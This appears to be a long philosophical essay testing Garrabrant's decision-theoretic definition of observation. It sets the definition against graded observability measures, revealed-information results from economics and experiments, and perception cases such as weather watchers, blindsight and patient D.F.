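Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its outputs. Under the original definitions, a system was either observable or not, and continuous measures of observability came later (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018, *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability*).

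Garrabrant hoped for something similar when he wrote *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. The simplest way to get a graded version is to let the third option in his test fail sometimes. Each pair of options is scored by the third option that most reliably leads to the world it should. The score is the lower of that option's success rates when the event holds and when the event does not. The lowest score among all pairs is the degree to which the agent observes the event. A woman observes the rain to degree 1 with a perfect sensor, 0.9 with the 90% sensor, and 0.55 with the 55% sensor.

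We need the two separate rates because rain may be rare. If it rained on one morning in a hundred, a woman who always left her umbrella at home would match "take it only if it rains" on 99% of mornings, even with the shutters closed.

Such a measure needs probabilities, which frames lack. It probably also needs to count some failures as worse than others, since getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella needlessly. It also weakens the closure theorem. If the woman can match any conditional on rain nine mornings in ten, and any conditional on wind nine mornings in ten, the earlier proof guarantees only that she can match conditionals on "wet or windy" eight mornings in ten. The errors add up as more events are combined, which led Dretske to insist on certainty.

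Nobody seems to have developed a measure like this for frames. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) extends frames to many agents and adds probabilities to some of Garrabrant's notions. For example, an agent can "manage" an event if it can bring the event about with at least a chosen probability, given how the other agents behave. But the paper keeps observability all or nothing.

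Garrabrant suggested relaxing the definition in *Category-theory-first approaches* in a different way, by requiring only some of the conditionals, such as those that vary continuously with what the agent observes. The argument that an agent cannot observe its own action could then fail. The policy "take the umbrella if and only if I don't take it" is impossible, but if *p* is the probability that the woman takes it, the rule "take it with probability 1 − *p*" is possible because *p* = ½ satisfies it. Every continuous rule of this kind has a solution. Garrabrant thought that such a version might cover game theory, where two players could each choose a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's.

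*Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024) already defines a numerical degree of observability, using possible courses of events, some of which look alike to an agent. In one example, a theft happens with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.1 it happens in a way that the agent can tell apart from every course of events without a theft. The degree of observability is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The rain alarm would also score 0.5 for rain. The 90% and 55% sensors would both score zero, because each of their readings can occur in either kind of weather. So the degree measures how often an agent can be certain, but it doesn't measure how reliable a fallible signal is. It also takes what looks alike to the agent as given, whereas Garrabrant wanted to derive it. But the logic can express whether an agent has a strategy that makes an event observable to her whatever the others do,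 so it suits cases where someone can go and look.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel, Bowling and colleagues come closer to measuring how much choices depend on observations. They consider an agent and an environment that exchange actions and observations, and define the agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its later actions, measured in bits. Its counterpart is empowerment, an existing measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment.

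They also prove a conservation law, under which the information shared between the actions and the observations equals the sum of the influence in each direction. In the three-digit game, suppose Yosef picks his first digit at random and copies Zoe's at the end. If Zoe also picks hers at random, his two digits share one bit with hers, and all of it is her influence on him. If she copies his first digit, they still share one bit, but all of it is his influence on her, because he knew what she would write. The law is a graded analogue of Garrabrant's theorem that nobody both observes and controls an event, since one bit cannot count fully in both directions.

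However, plasticity differs from what Garrabrant defined because it measures how much observations affect an agent that already has a fixed way of responding. A woman who takes her umbrella every day has no plasticity, even if she looks out at the street each morning and could leave it behind. The follow-up paper, *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), also fixes the environment, which moves the measure further towards what an agent does and away from what it could do. Abel and colleagues also assume a set of observations from the start, which builds in the input channel that Garrabrant wanted to do without.

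We could measure what she can do by the most mutual information that any policy of hers creates between the rain and her umbrella. This would be 0.53 bits with the 90% sensor, 0.007 bits with the 55% sensor and zero with the shutters closed. But an agent needs only one well-matched policy to score highly on this measure. The pine cone, which has only one policy, would score a full bit.

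## Inferring from choices what someone has observed

A neighbour across the road cannot see whether the woman's shutters are open, but every morning for a year he writes down the weather and whether she comes out with her umbrella. From his notes he can calculate how often she takes it on rainy days and on dry ones. Economists call such a record state-dependent stochastic choice data. They have worked out what an observer can infer from it about the chooser's private information, meaning information that she has and the observer does not.

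The neighbour needs to record the weather as well as whether the woman takes her umbrella. Caplin (2016) observes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive. If the neighbour recorded only the umbrella, he could not tell a woman who often mistakes wet mornings for dry ones from a woman who doesn't mind getting wet.

### The signal behind the choices

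Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, and she takes the umbrella on 80% of the rainy ones and 30% of the dry ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(rain | she takes it) = (½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

P(rain | she leaves it) = (½ × 0.2) / (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

Dean and Neligh call these probabilities revealed posteriors in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018). To get a signal from them, we pretend that each action follows exactly one reading. Her revealed signal is then "take it" on 80% of rainy mornings and 30% of dry ones, and "leave it" on the rest.

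Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, give a test for whether someone's choices could come from making the best possible use of a private signal. The choices pass if, for each action she took, she could not have done better by replacing it with the same alternative every time. As before, carrying the umbrella costs her 4 units and getting wet costs 10. The table shows how much each group of mornings adds to her average daily cost.

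| What she did | Share of mornings | Cost of what she did | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took it | 55% | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Left it | 45% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Neither switch would help, so she passes. Anybody who uses a signal optimally will pass, however many readings the signal has, because if taking the umbrella was best after each reading that led her to take it, it was also best on average across those readings. Conversely, anybody who passes could have been following the revealed signal, because taking the umbrella is best after "take it" and leaving it is best after "leave it". Caplin and Martin put no restriction on perception itself and assume only that people understand how their perceptions, however poor, relate to the consequences of their choices.

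A woman who took her umbrella on 60% of rainy mornings and 50% of dry ones would fail the test. On the mornings when she left it, she would lose an average of 2 units a day by getting wet, but would have lost only 1.8 by carrying it. If the pattern lasted long enough, though, it would be very unlikely to be luck, so she must have some information about the weather that she uses badly. A woman who carried her umbrella on every dry morning and never on a wet one would fail by far more, but she could hardly do this without knowing the weather perfectly. The test checks for both a signal and good use of it, so failing doesn't show that the signal is missing.

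If the neighbour assumes good use, he can learn something even without recording the weather. With no information, she would put the chance of rain at one half, which is above her threshold of 0.4, and would always take the umbrella. If she sometimes leaves it at home, she must be learning something. He can also rule out her leaving it on more than five mornings in six, because she leaves it only when she thinks the chance of rain is at most 0.4, and her estimates have to average 0.5. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) characterizes in general which frequencies of actions are consistent with some information, given what a person wants and initially believes. But if she looked at nothing and tossed a coin each morning, she would leave her umbrella half the time, and the neighbour would wrongly conclude that she had learned something about the rain.

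### When looking takes effort

People can also decide how carefully to look, and Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean added a second test for this. It compares choices across several tasks. Suppose a person is right with probability *q*₁ when the reward for being right is *r*₁, and with probability *q*₂ when it is *r*₂. Looking that carefully costs her *k*₁ in the first task and *k*₂ in the second. If she chooses well how carefully to look, she cannot gain by treating either task as she treats the other:

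*r*₁*q*₁ − *k*₁ ≥ *r*₁*q*₂ − *k*₂

*r*₂*q*₂ − *k*₂ ≥ *r*₂*q*₁ − *k*₁.

When we add the two lines, the unknown costs cancel and leave

(*r*₂ − *r*₁)(*q*₂ − *q*₁) ≥ 0,

so her accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. In general, swapping the revealed signals between tasks must not raise the total payoff. Choices pass both of these tests exactly when some cost of attention would explain them.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) gives a stricter condition for people who can learn freely up to a fixed limit. The costs then drop out of each line separately, and accuracy in the two tasks must be the same.

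### Judging coloured balls

Dean and Neligh ran both tests on students at New York University and Columbia. Each screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue, and the best action depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anybody could have counted the balls, but very few did. The experimenters recorded choices and did not ask students what they believed, partly because people may have no direct access to the beliefs behind their decisions.

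In one experiment, 52 students saw screens with either 49 or 51 red balls, each equally likely. A right answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to the chance of winning $40, and each student judged 50 screens at each reward level. At the lowest reward, students chose the action suited to 49 red balls on 74% of the screens that had 49 and 40% of those that had 51, so they were right 67% of the time. At the highest reward, these figures were 78% and 28%, so they were right 75% of the time. On average, the students passed both tests, and the rise in accuracy is evidence against the idea that they could learn freely up to a fixed limit. Individually, 81% showed no statistically significant violation of either test, 17% significantly violated only the attention test, and 2% only the action test. This standard is lenient because, with only 50 screens per reward level, it may miss some violations.

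The same data are evidence against the popular assumption that the cost of attention is proportional to the mutual information between the signal and the state. Under that assumption, the log odds of being right should be proportional to the reward, so somebody who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right well over 99% of the time for 95. Averaging over different people can distort this prediction, but the individual results also tend to contradict it. In 221 comparisons of individual students' accuracy at two rewards, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted 66 times and significantly faster 8 times.

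That cost also implies that states with the same payoffs are equally easy to tell apart from the rest. Dean and Neligh tested this with 23 students, who in effect had to say whether more than 50 balls were red. Contrary to this prediction, the students made more mistakes when the number was near 50, and each extra ball away from 50 raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Dean and Neligh's 2017 draft reports a different task, in which 24 students had to find the most common letter in a grid, and there the prediction held reasonably well. How hard something is to see therefore seems to depend on what it looks like as well as on the payoffs.

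In a further experiment, more relevant to the question about observation, 28 students did two tasks in random order. In one, they chose between a safe option, worth 50 points whatever the screen showed, and a second option, worth slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and clearly less if there were 49, so looking closely was hardly worth the trouble. The other task added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. On screens with 51 red balls, the students chose the second option 28.3% of the time without the third option and 55.6% of the time with it. The third option gave them a reason to look closely, and those who did often found that the second option was best. If people's information were fixed, adding an option could never make an existing one more popular, so the students evidently observed more because they had more to choose from.

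Other experiments suggest that people do not choose perfectly how carefully to look. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (2023), Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues varied the reward for accuracy and measured how much people would pay to make a task easier. People would pay more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged how much effort attention took them. In *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), people studied a grid, made a guess and then saw a peer's answer. A widely used class of models predicts that anyone who has studied the grid will stick to their guess. But around 20% of people who had studied it for at least ten seconds switched when the peer disagreed. One explanation is that looking becomes more tiring as it goes on, so they stopped before they were sure. Someone who saw only their first guesses could not have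 told how unsure they were.

### Recovering the whole signal from more menus

The neighbour's record has the same limitation. The woman took her umbrella on 80% of rainy mornings and 30% of dry ones, which fits a signal with two readings. It fits this signal equally well:

| Reading | On rainy mornings | On dry mornings | Chance of rain given the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain" | 50% | 0% | 1 |
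| "Unsure" | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |
| "Dry" | 20% | 70% | 0.22 |

Since 0.5 is above her threshold, she takes the umbrella after either of the first two readings, so the record is the same as with the two-reading signal. But with the three-reading signal she is certain of rain on a quarter of all mornings, while with the two-reading signal she is never more than 73% sure. To tell the signals apart, the neighbour has to change the options she can choose from, which economists call her menu. If she had only the awkward umbrella, which costs 9.2 to carry, she would take it on half of the rainy mornings with the three-reading signal and never with the two-reading one.

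Lu (2015), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, proves that a person's choices from enough menus reveal everything about such a signal. His main tool is to offer people an alternative of known value and vary that value. Suppose that each morning the woman can choose either a ticket that wins a prize if it rains or a ticket that wins the same prize with a known probability *t*. She picks the rain ticket when she thinks the chance of rain is above *t*. With the three-reading signal, she picks it on 55% of mornings if *t* is 0.4 and on 25% if *t* is 0.8. With the two-reading signal, she picks it on 55% of mornings if *t* is 0.4 and never if *t* is 0.8. Her choices as *t* goes from 0 to 1 show how often she holds each degree of belief. Lu shows that two people who choose with the same frequencies from every pair of options must have the same distribution of beliefs. (His theorem does not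 cover signals with a few separate readings, since they could leave her indifferent on some mornings but not others, but they make the method easiest to see.) He also shows that better information corresponds to more variable choices.

Lu's theorem does not need a record of the weather, so it recovers the distribution of a person's beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. The woman who mistakes a recording of last week's weather for a window varies her choice of ticket from day to day just as she would if the window were real. From her choices alone, we would credit her with excellent information about today's rain. She would fail Lu's further test, which compares choices with the actual states to check whether beliefs are accurate.

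Choices made the night before can also reveal what someone *expects* to learn. Suppose the woman can pay to keep the awkward umbrella in the hall, when her only alternative is to go without one. If she expects the three-reading signal, having the umbrella there is worth 0.2 a day to her, as much as the rain alarm was. If she expects to learn nothing, or to receive only the two-reading signal, it is worth nothing. *A theory of subjective learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) shows that a person's preferences among menus can identify the distribution of beliefs she expects to have or, in another version of the theory, a partition like the one between wet and dry. Lu compares these preferences with her later choices, and a mismatch shows that she was over- or underconfident about her information.

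The method assumes that extra options are never harmful in themselves. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a physician who has two accepted treatments and can make an experimental one available. Using her diagnostic report to give it to the right patients would raise the average result from 6 to 6.5. But people will later compare her choice with the best one in hindsight, and the average shortfall would rise from 2 to 3.5. If she gives that shortfall a weight above one third, she prefers not to have the experimental treatment available, even though she has the information to use it well. Her preferences among menus then determine only the least information and the least fear of blame that would explain them. Cheung and Wang prove that these preferences, together with her later choices of treatment, determine her information and her fear of blame exactly.

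### From evidence to definition

These results support the modest reading of the claim, on which choices are evidence of observation. They do not show that observing *consists in* having such choices, because each theorem assumes that a signal arrives and that the person uses it. The theorem then proves that, given enough choices, only one signal fits them. Similarly, a doctor may be able to identify an infection with certainty from its symptoms, but the infection does not consist in the symptoms.

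Any single menu of options also fails to reveal observations that don't affect the choice. A woman with a weightless umbrella takes it every day, whether her shutters are open or closed, so her choice doesn't show whether she has seen the weather or a cat in the street. Other menus, such as a bet on the rain or on the cat, would reveal these observations.

Considering every possible menu also brings what she *would* do closer to what she *could* do, and Garrabrant's definition is about what she could do. The neighbour will never see her take her umbrella only on dry days, because she has no reason to. If she could see the weather and somebody paid her enough, she would. Each of the four umbrella policies is the best one under some scheme of payments, so a woman who chooses well will follow each policy available to her under some scheme. For people who choose badly, what they would do can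 still differ from what they could do.

The experiment with the third option shows why this inference is difficult. If the woman knows that somebody will offer her a bet on the cat, she will look out for cats, and her bet will show what she can observe when she has a reason to, which may be more than she observed this morning. The offer therefore has to surprise her, after she has left the window and before she forgets. We can surprise her only once or twice a morning, so most of the menus have to remain hypothetical. We would have to ask what she would have chosen from each of them given the information she already had, which would make a definition of observation circular. A defender could avoid the circularity by holding fixed the physical state of her body and surroundings at the moment of the offer, but the definition would then depend on many facts about what she would have chosen from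 menus that nobody offered her.

Offering a wider menu of choices helps with the case of the friend in the street who holds the umbrella. If we consider only decisions about umbrellas, the woman has every option that a window would give her. But if we offer her a bet on the rain at her kitchen table, and she can't pass the decision to her friend, she can only guess. Under the definition, she then does not observe the rain, which is what most people would say. Cases remain in dispute when someone could match every such bet to the rain but seems not to perceive it, or perceives it but could not match any bet to it.

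## Perceiving without choosing, and choosing without perceiving

Whether someone can perceive without choosing, or choose without perceiving, depends on what counts as perceiving, and philosophers disagree about that. For example, if the woman looks through her kitchen window at a thermometer in the yard and reads three degrees, they would disagree about whether she has observed the temperature.

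### Three ways to read a thermometer

In his 1969 book *Seeing and Knowing*, Fred Dretske held that a person can see a thing without believing anything about it. By his definition, quoted in the forum discussion *Dretske on seeing*, a person sees a thing if she visually differentiates it from its immediate surroundings, meaning that it looks some way to her and looks different from what is around it. *Simple Remembering* (Schwartz 2022) calls this simple seeing and contrasts it with seeing *that* something is so, which requires belief and knowledge. A baby can see someone waving without knowing what waving is, and a person can see all the books on a shelf without noticing each one. In another of Dretske's examples, a man looking for a cufflink sees it in the drawer among other things but doesn't notice it, so he doesn't find it.

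Seeing that something is so can be direct or indirect. As Schwartz summarizes Dretske, a person sees directly that a thing has some feature if she sees the thing itself, it has the feature, it would look different without the feature, and, believing that last condition holds, she takes it to have the feature. The woman sees directly that the thermometer's column stands at three. She can't see directly that the air is at three degrees, because air at ten degrees looks the same. She learns the air temperature from the thermometer, as a driver learns from a gauge how much fuel is left.

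Bas van Fraassen restricts observation to the unaided senses, which leads to a similar answer. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, quotes him as saying that people *detect* things with instruments, whereas observation is perception and needs no instruments. On this view, the woman observes the thermometer and detects the temperature. But the reasoning that let him count Jupiter's moons as observable also applies to the cold in the yard, since she could step outside and feel it. Nobody could feel the difference between 3.1 and 3.2 degrees, so people can only detect that difference.

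Dudley Shapere's account of observation requires a source, a receptor, and something that carries information from one to the other, but it does not require the senses. Neutrinos from the Sun's core most likely reach a detector on Earth without interference, so Shapere held that physicists observe the core directly. Light from the core interacts with matter many times on its way out, so physicists who rely on it have to infer what the core is like. The thermometer's reading is direct if we take the source to be the air touching the bulb, because nothing comes between them. If we take the source to be the air at the far end of the yard, the case is more like that of the light than the neutrinos, because the warmth reaches the bulb only through countless collisions between molecules.

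*Shapere on Observation* objects that these examples are matters of probability, whereas Shapere's analysis is absolute. The paper rebuilds the analysis around how much the information changes on the way, but argues that even this version does not give a sufficient condition for observing. Ahmed instead objects to the assumption that direct methods are more trustworthy, arguing that trust should depend on how reliable the method and the theories behind it are in the particular case. That seems right for the thermometer, which indicates the temperature more reliably than a hand held out of the window.

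*Technology-Mediated Observation* describes Roberto Torretti's distinction between personal observation, which always involves awareness, and impersonal observation by an artifact, which doesn't require it. Paul Feyerabend imagined equipment that registers a quantity by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists could test a theory against the equipment's output just as well as against records of what people perceived. A thermometer that nobody reads also registers a quantity, but it makes no choices. On the decision-theoretic account, the woman observes the temperature if she can make her choice of coat depend on it, at least when the worlds considered include no faulty thermometers.

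### Watchers that cannot act

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that are rooted like trees and cannot move at all. He gave them a mental life much like ours, in a description that Overgaard (2012) quotes in *Visual perception and self-movement*. A weather watcher sees the sky and "hopes the clouds are bringing rain". It watches a seed lodge between two rocks, believes a tree may grow there, and hopes one will. Strawson concluded that the connection between seeing and moving is contingent, unless someone can show that the story is incoherent.

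Suppose a weather watcher faces some clouds, with hills behind it, and can do nothing about either. By Garrabrant's definition, it vacuously observes both, as any agent with only one option does. By the stricter version, which requires that the agent's choices make a difference, it observes neither. Neither definition distinguishes the clouds, which the watcher can see, from the hills, which it can't.

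Some people are in nearly the same position. A person with locked-in syndrome is awake and aware but can move little more than her eyes, and a few patients lose even that. Others have woken during surgery while drugs kept their muscles paralysed, and have later repeated what the surgeons said. A defender of the account can say that these surgical patients did have choices that depended on what they heard, because they could decide afterwards what to report. But then whether a patient heard the surgeon would depend on whether she survived to talk about it, and a patient who died during the operation could still have heard him.

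A few philosophers deny that a creature with no experience of moving could see what we see. *What do Weather Watchers See?* (2007) argues, against Strawson, that perceiving objects in space requires experience of one's own voluntary movements. Overgaard defends a weaker claim, based on the work of Edmund Husserl. When you look at a cup, only one side of it faces you, yet you see a solid thing with a back. Husserl explains this by your implicit grasp of what you would see if you moved.

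Overgaard considers a creature that cannot think of itself as moving or being moved. When a circle in its visual field slowly flattens into an ellipse, the rim of a cup might be changing shape or tilting away, or the creature might be changing position. Overgaard argues that the creature could not make sense of the difference between a rim that changes shape and one that tilts, because it has no idea of a move that would bring the circle back. He concludes that we cannot fully understand how it could see a solid object out in the world, though he allows that supposing it does may not be contradictory.

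Even if he is right, this gives little support to the decision-theoretic account. In Strawson's story, the watchers move about when young and take root later, so they can understand movement. Overgaard also accepts that people who become completely paralysed can still see, because they keep their grasp of how things would look if they moved. He doubts that the movement has to be active, so a creature might learn enough from being carried around. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, makes the stronger claim that all perception is intrinsically active and gets its content from the perceiver's skilful activity. But this skill is a grasp of how appearances change with movement, which a paralysed woman could keep while being unable to make anything she does depend on the rain.

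### Choosing what to think about

A more promising defence is that a weather watcher makes choices inside its head. Suppose it can decide to count when it rains and recite a poem when it is dry, or the reverse, or to do one of them whatever the weather. If the worlds include what it is thinking about, its frame has the same structure as the one for the open shutters, so it observes the rain. It has no such policies for rain on the hills behind it, so the account now distinguishes what the watcher sees from what it doesn't.

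People do make inner choices of this kind. In 2010, Martin Monti, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported that a patient who could not communicate at the bedside had answered yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner. He imagined playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. His choice of what to imagine depended on what he had heard, so by the decision-theoretic account he observed the questions. The scanner only let other people find this out, and he would have observed the questions without it.

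This defence works only if worlds include what the watcher thinks about but not which policy led it to think about that, since a record of the policy would prevent the watcher from observing the rain.

It also needs a watcher that controls its thoughts, but we can imagine one that doesn't. Its attention goes wherever a flash or a movement draws it, and its thoughts drift as they do in a dream. It sees the rain and is glad of it without choosing to be. This description seems no less coherent than Strawson's original, and most people have spent whole minutes in something like this state. If such a watcher is possible, perceiving does not require choices of any kind.

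Whether *observing* requires them is less clear. On the perceptual view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observing also involves attending to the details of an experience. The man with the cufflink saw it in Dretske's sense, but it would be odd to say that he observed it. The decision-theoretic account gives the same result, since he wanted to find the cufflink but could not make picking it up depend on its being there. This account is therefore closer to ordinary usage than simple seeing is. But the passive watcher can notice things too. When lightning draws its attention and it follows the flash across the sky, it seems to have observed the lightning, even though it had no choice about doing so.

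### Guessing right about things unseen

Damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the surface of the brain, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with first showing that such patients can correctly guess where a stimulus is in the blind area while insisting they see nothing there. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues named this blindsight.

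*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early tests of their patient, a man known as DB. The researchers flashed a light in his blind area and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but when he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also guess well above chance whether he had been shown an X or an O, or a horizontal or a vertical line, and he did better with larger figures.

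By Dretske's definition, DB did not see the X, because it did not look any way to him, but his answers still depended on it. If DB really saw nothing, his case is the example a critic needs to argue that someone can choose without perceiving.

He may instead have had faint vision and been cautious about reporting it. Psychologists separate caution from sensitivity with a measure called *d′*. Let *z* convert a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

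*d′* = *z*(rate of "yes" when there is a light) − *z*(rate of "yes" when there is none).

Suppose a cautious patient says "yes" on 16% of trials with a light and 2.3% of trials without one. These proportions correspond to points one and two standard deviations below the mean of a normal curve, so *d′* = −1 − (−2) = 1. If half the trials have a light, she is right only 57% of the time and nearly always says she saw nothing. If she instead has to pick which of two intervals contained a light, the standard model predicts that she will be right 76% of the time with the same *d′*. She would look like a case of blindsight, but the difference would be due entirely to the form of the question.

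*Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* calls for more systematic use of *d′* for this reason. It also reports that Azzopardi and Cowey measured *d′* in a patient, GY, and found that it differed between yes-or-no questions and forced choices, which caution alone cannot explain.

Other evidence favours the view that blindsight is faint vision. Morten Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a patient called GR. Two experiments reproduced the usual signs of blindsight. In a third, GR rated her experience on a scale with several levels instead of saying only whether she had seen something. Her guesses were better than chance only when she reported at least a weak experience, not when she chose the lowest level, "nothing seen". Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, had a patient called SL judge orientation, colour, contrast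 and motion in her blind area, and also concluded that different measures of awareness give different results. According to *The nature of blindsight*, wording matters too, since some patients do better when told to report being "aware" of a signal than when told to report "seeing" one.

*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) draws on such studies to suggest that what remains in blindsight may be weak conscious vision, though it does not deny that true blindsight is possible. However, *Unconscious knowledge* notes that some patients report an awareness that isn't visual. On a graded scale, a patient with a strong hunch but no visual experience might choose "weak experience" because no other answer fits better. The results for GR make it hard to treat blindsight as an established case of vision without any experience, but they come from one patient, and GY's results point the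 other way.

If blindsight is faint conscious vision, it is another noisy signal, and the perceptual and decision-theoretic accounts agree about it. If it is unconscious, the accounts disagree, but less than they first seem to. DB made mistakes, so by Garrabrant's all-or-nothing test he didn't observe whether the figure was an X. He observed it to some degree only by the graded version of the test.

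### The card and the slot

Patient D.F. lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that she perceives brightness, colour and texture normally but has trouble telling shapes, orientations and distances apart. In Dretske's sense she can see a slot in a disc, but she seems to have no experience of the slot's angle.

*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes the main experiments. David Milner and colleagues set a large slot at random angles and asked D.F. to report the angle, and later asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot. Melvyn Goodale and colleagues repeated the test and added a matching task. *Sharing the World* describes a later study by Thomas Schenk that used dots instead of a slot.

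| Task | D.F.'s performance |
|---|---|
| Describe or otherwise report the slot's angle | little or no relation to the real angle |
| Match the slot's angle with a hand-held plaque, keeping her arm still | failed |
| Reach out and put her hand, a card or the plaque through the slot | no difficulty |
| Judge which dot is nearer to her finger | preserved |
| Judge which dot is nearer to a cross | impaired |

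She started each reach at arm's length, and video showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it started moving, so she was not feeling for the slot by touch. She also used her hand in the matching task, so her trouble was not just with putting the angle into words.

By Garrabrant's definition, D.F. doesn't observe the slot's angle, so she isn't an example of choosing without perceiving, even though the angle of her card depends on a slot whose angle she can't see. Suppose her options are to post the card or to leave it on the table. To observe whether the slot is upright, she would also need the option of posting the card if the slot is upright and leaving it on the table if it isn't. Judging by her reports and her attempts at matching, she can't do that. She can decide to post the card, and her hand then turns to suit the slot without any further decision. Her choices are like those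 of the woman behind closed shutters.

D.F. may have a way around this. If she could feel her hand turn as she reached, she could start to post the card, notice her hand's angle, and put the card back if her hand was turning level. She would then observe the slot's angle provided she began to reach, much as the program in the hot machine can determine whether a number is prime provided it heats up. Keeping her arm still in the matching task removed this source of information.

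Milner and Goodale explained her abilities by distinguishing two pathways in the brain. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) write in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* that the ventral stream is critical to building what we consciously see, while the dorsal stream guides actions such as grasping. *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* describes the opposite disorder, optic ataxia, in which patients can fluently describe what they see but have severe difficulty acting on it. On the decision-theoretic account, such a patient observes an object's angle for the purpose of talking about it but not for picking it up.

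Later results complicate this division. *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* (Hesse and Schenk, 2013) reports that D.F.'s reaching and grasping are impaired for targets away from the centre of her vision. This may be because some movements need the ventral stream, or because her brain has a small second area of damage. D.F. can also say which of Schenk's dots is nearer to her finger, which is a perceptual judgement. Her success may depend less on whether a task calls for action than on whether the information concerns positions relative to her hand. Either way, D.F. can make some deliberate answers depend on what she sees but not others, and a list of the answers she can give describes her condition better than "acts without perceiving".

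### Which dependences are decisions

The conclusion about D.F. assumed that posting the card was a decision but turning the hand was not. Many things depend on their surroundings without deciding anything, so the account needs a way to distinguish decisions from other kinds of dependence.

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and can't follow any other policy. Its owner can also leave the heating on, switch it off, or reverse the wires so that it heats only a warm room. Together, the owner and the thermostat have all four policies, so they observe whether the room is cold. Frames don't determine whether the choice of wiring belongs to the owner or the thermostat. If we treat it as the thermostat's own, as Rohin Shah treated the choice of a neural network's parameters, the thermostat observes whether the room is cold without the owner.

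Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, discusses machines that raise the same problem. The simplest sorts circles from squares without electronics, using a round hole and a square hole sized so that each shape can fall only through its own. More elaborate machines use sensors, and Strawson's most extreme example is an imagined living being with excellent blindsight and no experience. He thinks there is often no right answer to whether such a sorting ability is mental, and he then stipulates that only a being capable of experience can have mental properties. Garrabrant would use a different criterion, which the machine with two holes fails because it cannot put the shapes in the wrong boxes, but which the blindsighted being might pass.

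Schwarz reads "can" so that an agent's options depend on what it would decide if it had different beliefs and desires. This gives a principled reason to exclude the thermostat, which has no beliefs or desires to vary. It also excludes reflexes. A puff of air makes the woman blink whatever she wants, so the blink is not one of her decisions, though she may also feel the puff and decide to turn her head. But the account now needs a theory of belief and desire, so it no longer starts from options alone, and Garrabrant had hoped to explain belief partly through choice.

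A forced guess is different from a reflex, even though the patient did not volunteer it, because an X isn't tied to one particular response. The experimenters could have asked DB to press either the left or the right button for an X, and presumably he could have done either. *Unconscious knowledge* treats some blindsight patients' ability to grasp objects in the blind area or walk around obstacles as more interesting, especially the walking, because nobody sets them that task. Garrabrant's standard ranks the guessing higher. If a patient walks around a chair but couldn't decide to stop beside it, he has fewer choices that depend on the chair than a man who can only guess whether it is there but can use his guess however he likes.

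### Ready for use, and guided by facts

Blindsight patients usually guess what is in their blind area only when someone asks them to. In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a patient who had learned to prompt himself. This "superblindsighter" finds himself knowing that there is an X in his blind area, without any visual experience of it. Block used the case to separate two meanings of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. The superblindsighter has access consciousness of the X without phenomenal consciousness of it.

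If we make him perfectly reliable, he passes Garrabrant's test as well, since he can make any of his actions depend on whether there is an X. Here the account really does conflict with Dretske's. Neither verdict is obvious, but most people would probably grant that this man can *tell* that there is an X, and Shapere's physicists do no more than that when they observe the Sun's core. The account is therefore much more plausible for choice without experience than for the passive watcher, who has experience but no choice.

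Access consciousness still differs from observing in Garrabrant's sense, because it requires a state in the person's own mind. The woman whose friend waits in the street with her umbrella has choices that depend on the rain, but nothing in her mind represents that it is raining. Block also doesn't require that every conditional policy be available to the person. A content can be ready for use in reasoning even if a promise or a compulsion prevents the person from using it in some ways.

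John Hyman's *How Knowledge Works* (1999) sets out another closely related view, that knowing a fact is an ability to be guided by it, that is, to do things for the reason that it is so. "Doing things" here includes believing, wanting and doubting, so the account accommodates weather watchers much more easily. A watcher that hopes for a tree because a seed has lodged between the rocks is guided by a fact, even if it never chose to hope. The account is also stricter about forced guesses. DB took himself to be guessing, so on this account he did not answer "X" for the reason that there was an X, and he did not know that there was one.

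Garrabrant could adopt Hyman's wider list, so that hopes and beliefs also count as things that may depend on what an agent observes. The passive watcher would then pass some version of the test. But hopes and beliefs are mostly not options an agent can choose, so the account would no longer explain observation in terms of choice.

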